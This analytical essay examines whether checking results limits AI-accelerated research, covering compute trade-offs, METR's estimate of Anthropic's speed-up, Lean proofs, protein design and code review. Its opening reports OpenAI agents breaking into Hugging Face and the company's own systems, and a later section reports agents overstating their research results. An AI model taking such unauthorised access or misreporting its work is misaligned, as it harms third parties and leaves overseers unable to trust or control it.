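OpenAI's safety restrictions in the summer of 2026 produced a natural experiment on the value of chips. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and compromised OpenAI's own research systems, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities and restricted work on the model to more secure systems. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved to other models, and this shift made up for about 85% of the fall.

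The speed of this switch suggests that researchers had a queue of experiments waiting for chips, though it does not show how useful those experiments were. The two-week pause shows a different limit, because OpenAI had the chips and the model but did not trust its agents or its monitoring enough to continue. Over the first nine months of the year, the workweeks its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and the absolute increase was the largest of any research area it tracked. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Some of this work is evaluation, but the figures do not separate it from the rest.

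The November report also included a survey in which the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. This gives a rough exchange rate between chips and people. If progress is proportional to C^a × L^b, where C is compute and L is headcount, the two losses are equally bad when

0.7^a = 0.6^b

which makes a about 1.43 times b. A 1% cut in compute would then slow progress about 1.4 times as much as a 1% cut in headcount. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic gives labour slightly more weight than compute, so the two companies may differ, or people may answer hypothetical questions badly. The survey also cannot isolate evaluation, because losing headcount means losing people who judge results as well as people who produce them.

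### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's evidence on coding is harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

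Claude improved greatly on both the speed test, which has an exact score, and the loosely specified tasks, which probably do not. This fits Todd's view that hard-to-check work lags but is not blocked. This evidence is not decisive, because a vague request such as "Make this page load properly" can have a result that is easy to check.

In a July research note, METR (2026) examined what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. Coding agents alone would make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions, if each new line is worth as much as an old one. But METR lists several reasons why new lines may be worth less. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. Researchers may be writing code because it is fun. They may also be producing a lot of low-stakes code that nobody would have written before,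 worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

The last possibility could account for most of the increase. If one eighth of today's code is the old kind and the rest is worth 10% as much per line, total value has risen only 1.7-fold. To find out, Anthropic would have to judge what each piece of code contributed, which a line count doesn't measure.

### Interpreting the results

People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up. According to The Rundown AI, staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

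Owen tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and Epoch AI published the results in October 2026. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

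Experiments can measure how much a training method helps, so these low scores are not explained by the lack of a way to check results. The agents lacked either good ideas or the skill to develop them. The newer models' results suggest that both matter, because those models knew the idea but still did not reproduce its full benefit.

But the agents' write-ups also overstated their results. A laboratory that relied on them would have promoted methods that hardly worked. If 100 agents each submit a report like this, someone has to repeat the experiments or read the code to find the few whose claims are correct. The test therefore shows that agents doing research lack ideas, and that the laboratory also lacks enough evaluation to decide which results to accept.

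*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished research projects, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published papers. The agents did all the engineering. Researchers from the original projects then reviewed the results and rejected both.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be unusually hard on rival attempts at their own question. But the pattern matches METR's experience with evaluation design, where agents wrote complete proposals that its staff would not use. Whether research looks finished is a poor guide to whether it is good. The best judges in this case were people who had already done the research, and a laboratory will rarely have such people for a new question.

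### Choosing what to study

OpenAI classifies its agents' work using Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. All the categories grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced. That small share is only weak evidence that people make all the plans, because planning takes few words. An agent can choose a research direction in one sentence and then write 10,000 lines of code to pursue it.

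Staff accounts are more informative. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff attributed the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development to people. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so a person still chooses the task. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the 26% figure.

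An interview study by Field and colleagues, which appeared in March 2026, provides some evidence on whether the difficulty is in having ideas or in recognising good ones. They invited 182 researchers found through published papers, conference workshops and referrals, and 25 took part in interviews of 40–60 minutes each. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. One author identified the themes in the transcripts, and Claude sorted the participants' positions on some questions.

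Participants mentioned compute most often as a limit. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many thought AI lacked creativity. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because AI can easily produce many ideas but cannot reliably tell good ones from bad.

One PhD student explained why AI might find it hard to recognise valuable research ideas. Most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the valuable ones. Models tend to learn what is typical, which doesn't help them much in recognising exceptions.

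The formula for accepted answers shows how hard it is to identify breakthrough ideas. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough, and a judge approves 90% of breakthroughs and 5% of everything else. Fewer than 2% of the ideas it approves will be breakthroughs. But the laboratory would have to test only about 51 ideas instead of 1,000, so even this unreliable judge could save 95% of the experiments. A laboratory with more chips could test more ideas and so manage with a worse judge.

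Only two of 25 researchers made the point about validation, which is thin support for the claim that evaluation is the main constraint. Others may have agreed without saying so, since the interviewers did not ask everyone about it. One scientist at a leading company expected human time to stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate their own answers. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that AI companies have since reported.

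For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought interviewed five researchers from leading AI companies and asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The researchers thought compute for experiments would probably be the bottleneck. But if those skills include research taste, the scenario also supplies 900 times as much expert judgement, so it is not surprising that they didn't name judgement as the bottleneck.

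### How fast Anthropic is moving

If a shortage of evaluation capped progress in AI research, adding AI researchers should have little effect on how fast models improve. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

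METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

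Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap arose because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, then the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

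That is compatible with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what it told METR was confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which was right. The 80% figure depends on that judgement more than the 1.9 figure does.

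METR had criticized weaker evidence from the same company. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating their own productivity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

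Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against a version of the evaluation claim in which human checking has already capped AI research. If it had, cheaper AI labour would have added to the queue of unchecked work without speeding up improvement. Either checking was not the binding constraint, or AI increased the supply of checking too.

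But the evidence mainly covers tasks with clear answers. An index built from benchmarks can rise twice as fast as before while progress on judgement, long-term planning or useful legal advice speeds up only slightly. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence about research with checkable goals, but weak evidence about other research.

### Pretraining loss as a test

Pretraining research has one of the easiest and most exact measures in AI, which is a model's score on unseen text. Scoring takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to score a million tokens. A large training run takes about 10^26 operations, or about 500 million times as many. Researchers can calculate the score without expert reviewers, and they have no reason to disagree about the result.

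If evaluation is the binding constraint, AI-assisted research should move fastest here. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, which seems to support this prediction.

However, loss was just as easy to measure in 2022, so easy measurement alone can't explain why progress has sped up since then. Agents may have become good enough to use this measure to make progress, in which case easy evaluation was necessary for the acceleration but did not cause it.

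Accounts from OpenAI staff give this some support, because they mention pretraining as an area where Codex contributed ideas. But if people supplied the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, agents' ideas can explain only the latest part of the acceleration. Agents could still have helped earlier by writing code and running experiments faster.

Compute is another possible explanation. OpenAI reports that each active experimenter ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but that its compute supply had also grown a great deal since 2025. A steady increase in training compute would not be enough to produce an acceleration, which requires either faster growth in compute than before or better methods. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by roughly the same proportion. If that proportion is 10%, the reducible part falls from 1 to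 0.9 and then to 0.81, so each reduction is smaller than the last.

It could also have come from work that OpenAI had put off, as gw suggested, in which case OpenAI was catching up and the recent pace would not last. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so training on a larger share of code could also have lowered the loss without improving the models' predictions of other text as much.

OpenAI could distinguish between some of these explanations by training a small model every month with the same amount of compute and its best current methods. If the loss of these models also fell much faster in 2026, larger training runs would not be the reason. A record of which improvements came from people and which from agents would help distinguish between the remaining explanations.

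Showing that evaluation limits research elsewhere would require evidence that OpenAI made much less progress on hard-to-measure goals with similar staff, agents and chips. OpenAI has published no comparable data series for such a goal, and one would be hard to construct because the goal would have to be measurable enough to plot. The fall in loss is consistent with the evaluation claim, but also with the view that compute and good ideas determine how fast research advances.

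Loss is also only a stand-in for what developers want. In Kaplan's figures, one model has a lower loss than another but also a lower capability score. A laboratory could therefore reduce loss quickly but make much less progress on the models it sells.

When publishing the data, Pachocki wrote that AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it has brought in mathematics. Both fields have exact measures, but checking a proof by computer takes very little compute, while a new pretraining method can't be scored until a researcher has trained a model with it.

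## What limits AI in mathematics and the natural sciences

A researcher can test a mathematical idea on a computer, but testing an idea in biology may require growing cells or treating patients. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

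| Type of result | Who or what checks it | Typical wait | What remains uncertain after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Minutes | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Proof in ordinary language | Expert readers | Weeks to years | Whether the readers missed a mistake |
| Protein that should stick to a target | A laboratory | Days to months | Whether it is safe and useful in the body |
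| Medicine | Trials in patients | Years | Rare or late side effects |

AI has advanced fastest in the fields at the top of this table, as the evaluation claim predicts. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI's recent successes in mathematics have had no equivalent in drug discovery or experimental biology. But mathematics also needs no equipment or materials, and mathematicians have written down much of what they know. Comparing whole fields can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of fast checking, so it helps to look at what delayed particular results.

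### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, someone could use it to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. They define "even": a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k.
2. They state the theorem: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. They write the proof. By the definition, a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m, so a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
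4. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from theorems it has already checked. To get from 2k + 2m to 2(k + m), for example, it needs the distributive law.

People who rely on a Lean proof have to trust the kernel, the program that checks the proof, but not the proof's author. If an AI model writes 10,000 lines with one false step, the kernel rejects the proof. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" in its place, but Lean then warns that the proof is incomplete. A laboratory can therefore make as many attempts as its budget allows without accumulating false proofs.

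Lean helps much less during the search for a proof. It can confirm that a finished step is correct, but it can't show whether an unfinished proof is nearly right or hopeless. A person or a model still has to judge which approach is worth pursuing.

AI can also make progress on proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, has a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that checks them and sends flawed ones back for revision. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a contest called First Proof, the best result of any entrant.

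### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with part of the fluid reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI began with the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and that nearly 100 AI agents found a blow-up there in about 50 hours. The company then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes. They exchanged almost five million messages and had a proof after 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

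The search used about 880,000 agent-hours, compared with 5,000 for Euler. If translating the proof into Lean had taken no time, OpenAI would have had its checked result only 16% sooner. Checking was therefore not the main limit on this project. OpenAI needed capable models, a lot of compute and a good starting idea.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had the idea of building a solution from an infinite series of layers, each of which behaves well by itself, so that the combination blows up. In their work, the combined force was too rough to meet the terms of the prize. The AI-assisted teams found ways to keep it smooth.

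One of those teams was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. After most of a year of slow progress, they had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read". They were still working on a more elegant write-up 16 days later, when news of their progress reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster and Alpöge decided to publish. They held back another result, on an easier version of Navier–Stokes, because Lean had not finished checking it and they had no presentable write-up.

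A smaller case separates the effect of the checker from that of the model more clearly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that in 2016 he proved a limit on how often players who share quantum entanglement can win many copies of a game at once. He showed that their chances fall polynomially with the number of copies, but left open whether they fall exponentially. With 20 copies, that could be the difference between one chance in 20 and one in a million. Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on the question, and it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI had a proof. The proof checker Lean was available the whole time, so the difference must have come from a better model, a longer search or better direction.

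### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions, but the definitions may be wrong. Suppose the definition in the proof about even numbers had allowed k to be a fraction. Every whole number would then count as even, since 3 = 2 × 1.5. Lean would still accept the theorem, although the theorem would not be about even numbers in the usual sense.

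An error in a formal statement is easier to miss when the proof is long. For Navier–Stokes, the statement has to specify a smooth force and three-dimensional space without a boundary. If it left out "smooth", Lean could accept a proof that did not meet the terms of the prize. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine explains.

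Another Clay problem is to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined and has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. In *New Member*, a July 2025 post on a Lean forum, Washburn (2025) asked for feedback on 9,250 lines of Lean that were meant to prove both. The code had no skipped steps and no added axioms, but it rested on a framework that Washburn had developed. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the definitions in those files, but someone has to read the definitions to tell whether they describe the theory that physicists use. The problem still counted as open when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

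Mathematicians also want to understand proofs. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Yuen presumed that the OpenAI proof was correct before reading it, partly because he had heard of a Lean version. A mathematician who does this can safely use the theorem, but won't learn methods from the proof that could help with the next problem. AI systems that build on each other's proofs may not need people to understand them, in which case the slow pace of human reading would hold back human mathematics more than AI.

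Lean doesn't measure a problem's importance either. A person chose the Navier-Stokes problem long before any agent worked on it. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* notes that the problem has no clear practical value. The mathematician Terence Tao calls such questions "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of scientists, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

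Credit is harder still to settle by computer, because a checked proof contains no record of where its ideas came from. OpenAI admits that rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work inspired its own attempt, and that the pair were first with the Euler result. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from work the pair did using OpenAI's models, which OpenAI denies. Both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If mathematicians come to fear that AI companies will use their unpublished work, they may share less of it, and future searches would have fewer ideas to start from.

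### Proteins that have to stick

In biology, answering even a simple question about a new design usually requires laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes proteins that general-purpose models designed by reasoning and writing code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the laboratory results.

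| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned pieces of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two tasks are easier because the model starts from a protein that already binds. On the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate among designs that had already passed computer screening. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, achieved 19% in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because the targets and test conditions differed.

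A better design model can make up for a shortage of laboratory tests. If each design has a 10.9% chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory needs to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. At 19%, it needs to test 15.

OpenAI's latest internal model may design proteins better than RFdiffusion or GPT-6.2. On MotifBench, which scores designs by computer, 43.7% of its structures met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. But no laboratory has yet confirmed the new model's advantage, and a design that passes these computer checks can still fail to bind.

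Anthropic had run a similar test in the summer. Two of its models worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time, with no human input into the design decisions. They researched each target, installed open-source design tools and ranked their candidates. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that the models produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested the designs, which included binders for 14 of the 15 targets. AI can now do most of the design work in a day or two, so laboratory testing probably takes most of the time in such a project.

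### From a promising molecule to a medicine

A protein that binds its target may still be toxic, break down too quickly or have no effect on the disease. Each later test measures something different and takes longer.

AI's help with the early stages of research can be impressive. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system, chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better. Dividing the same five drugs at random into a group of two and a group of three would put both effective drugs in the larger group 30% of the time.

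The microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a question that his team had spent most of a decade answering. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the team's unpublished answer. Google DeepMind writes that having this insight at the start would have saved the team years, but the team would still have needed experiments to find out which of the five hypotheses was right. Penadés could recognise the right one immediately only because his team had already done the experiments.

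Faster discovery has a limited effect on how long a medicine takes to reach patients. Suppose finding a candidate takes three years and testing it takes seven. If AI reduces the first stage to a month, the whole process still takes just over seven years. Choosing candidates that are likelier to work could help more. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and better selection raises that to one in five, the same number of trials yields twice as many medicines. But researchers would need years of trial results to be confident that the success rate had doubled.

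### Saved hours and untested ideas

The best evidence on whether this pattern extends across science is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. It found that scientists save an average of nearly seven hours a week by using AI and put most of that time back into research. That average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all scientists is probably lower.

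Checking AI's output uses up some of the time AI saves. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. That is substantial, but most users still save considerable time overall.

The larger problem comes later in the process. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about 25%. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

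A growing backlog of untested ideas does not by itself show that testing is the binding constraint. Scientists have always had more ideas than they could test, and another test is worth little if the ideas are poor. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the survey did not measure the quality of the ideas, though he suspects that many are worth considering. AI can also speed up testing, at least where the test is a calculation, as the scientists whose backlog shrank illustrate.

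Better selection of ideas could also relieve the backlog, since even an unreliable way of judging them can spare a laboratory most of its experiments. But current models are not very good at it. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that AI had generated from their own papers, using criteria such as novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. Leading models agreed only weakly with their ratings. A small open model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better, and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are. But the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings may learn the same preference. About half of the scientists in Codreanu's survey said that AI already encouraged them to choose safer projects.

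Grant reviewers also face a backlog. They could once treat clear writing as a rough sign of a careful applicant, but AI can now write a polished application for anyone. Google DeepMind notes that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. In this case, AI has reduced evaluation capacity by making an old, easy-to-check signal less reliable.

### When an experiment is evaluation

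Critics of the claim that evaluation is the binding constraint can argue that biology is short of equipment, time and permission, and that calling these shortages a lack of evaluation makes the term too broad to be useful.

An experiment is evaluation when it judges particular candidates, as when a laboratory tests whether 322 designed proteins bind their targets. Measuring thousands of natural proteins to learn how binding works is data gathering, because there is no candidate to judge. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the experiment would still be needed if a computer could instantly and correctly score any finished design. The laboratory could then cancel the tests on the 322 proteins, but a model that had never learned what makes proteins bind might still need the measurements of natural proteins to come up with good designs. Many experiments do both jobs, as when researchers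 train the next model on the designs that failed.

Most drug trials are evaluation by this definition, so the claim that evaluation limits drug discovery is largely correct. But the remedy depends on why the evaluation is slow, and laboratories may not need more judges.

Money can relieve a shortage of equipment. Many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. In an automated laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 proposed experiments and robots ran them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* reports that this work cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

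Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is "a hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to generate and to verify. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks therefore worked with a protein that glows green, which gives a fast and clear signal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, when the researchers tried 12 other proteins, a common test could detect only six of them. People also still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. The project shows that automation can speed up biology when there is a good signal to measure, but many biological questions lack one.

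Money does less to speed up research when the delay comes from a natural process such as cell growth. Suppose a search takes ten rounds, each building on the results of the last, and each round requires growing cells for three weeks. The search takes 30 weeks whether the laboratory tests ten or 10,000 candidates per round. If a computer scored the candidates instead, as in AlphaEvolve's searches, and took one minute per round, the search would take ten minutes. More equipment shortens the biological search only if testing more candidates at once reduces the number of rounds. A model that proposes better candidates can also reduce the number of rounds, so stronger AI still helps when the tests can't go any faster.

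Regulatory approval is a separate obstacle for new drugs. Regulators require trials partly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a drug will do in the body. A much better computer model would weaken that reason, but regulators would first want evidence that its predictions were right, and that evidence would have to come from trials.

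## What limits AI at work in companies

Delegating a job to AI saves a company time only if checking and repairing the result takes less time than doing the job by hand. Let D be the time an employee needs to do the job, V the time to check the AI's version, R the time to repair a version that fails, and q the share of versions that fail. On average, delegation pays when

V + qR < D

Suppose an employee takes 60 minutes to summarise a contract. Checking an AI summary against the contract takes 20 minutes, half of the summaries fail, and repairing a failed one takes 50 minutes. Using the AI then takes 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45 minutes on average, which saves 15 minutes. If a better model never failed, checking would still take 20 minutes, so the employee could work at most three times as fast. If half the summaries failed and checking took 40 minutes, using the AI would take 65 minutes on average,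 5 minutes longer than working without it.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure costs L in working time, delegation pays when

V + q(1 − m)R + qmL < D

If the employee misses one failure in ten, delegation takes 42.5 minutes plus 5% of L, the time lost to a missed mistake. It saves time only if L is less than about six hours, and a wrong cancellation date could easily waste more time than that. But people also make mistakes when they work by hand. If 2% of the employee's own summaries contained an unnoticed mistake that wasted as much time, delegation would save time until L reached nearly ten hours.

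### Trials with software developers

The best-known trial of AI at work found that it slowed developers down. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in early 2025 on mature open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

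Checking explains only part of the slowdown. Willison notes that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. If that share held throughout the trial, they would still have been about 8% slower without the reviewing and cleanup. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write instructions and wait for answers.

Those results are now out of date, but METR has struggled to replace them. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable because between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided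 tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The true gain is therefore probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Reported speed may have risen more than value because people use AI for tasks that it makes quick but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Even the lower figures may be too high, since developers in the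 first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double patches merged per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 patches by 802 developers there. The company shared its data but had no part in the analysis.

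| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Patches with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Patches with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Patches with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling in output happened across all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The median patch grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

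The number of patches rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three patches a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. The number of patches with comments therefore rose only about 1.7-fold, and the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. If the company had required careful human review of every patch, its output could not have grown nearly as fast. Output kept growing because the company let AI do much of the reviewing and, late in the study, began approving some patches automatically.

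Human evaluation capacity clearly failed to keep up in this case, and the company clearly found a way around the shortage. It is harder to tell whether code quality suffered as a result. The share of patches that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written patches with unusually many bug fixes. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change later.

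Review also does not clearly explain why AI helped more in newer code repositories than in older ones. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Changes to older code may be harder to review, harder for AI to write, or both.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) found a smaller gain in a larger study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. They studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft and estimated that early users of two coding agents merged 24% more patches than they otherwise would have. The gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the agents, and merged patches are as imperfect a measure of value here as elsewhere.

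Companies that sell software for managing development report more trouble. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers showing that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per patch all grew several times faster than developers' output. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites CircleCI's finding that automated build-and-test runs rose 59%, while the median team's runs on the main branch, which it releases from, fell 7%. Faros AI and CircleCI both profit when customers worry about quality. But their figures cover problems that He and colleagues could not measure, so the flat rate of undone patches at one company is not enough to dismiss those figures.

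### How much AI-written code goes unread

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much of it people read. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code but that engineers approve all of it. *Vibe Coding* reports that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 merged patches a week with no human-written code, though people may still read them.

On public GitHub projects, unread code has become less common, the opposite of what happened at the company He and colleagues studied. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written patches merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written patches. But in 40% of agent-written patches the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent, compared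 with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' patches get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

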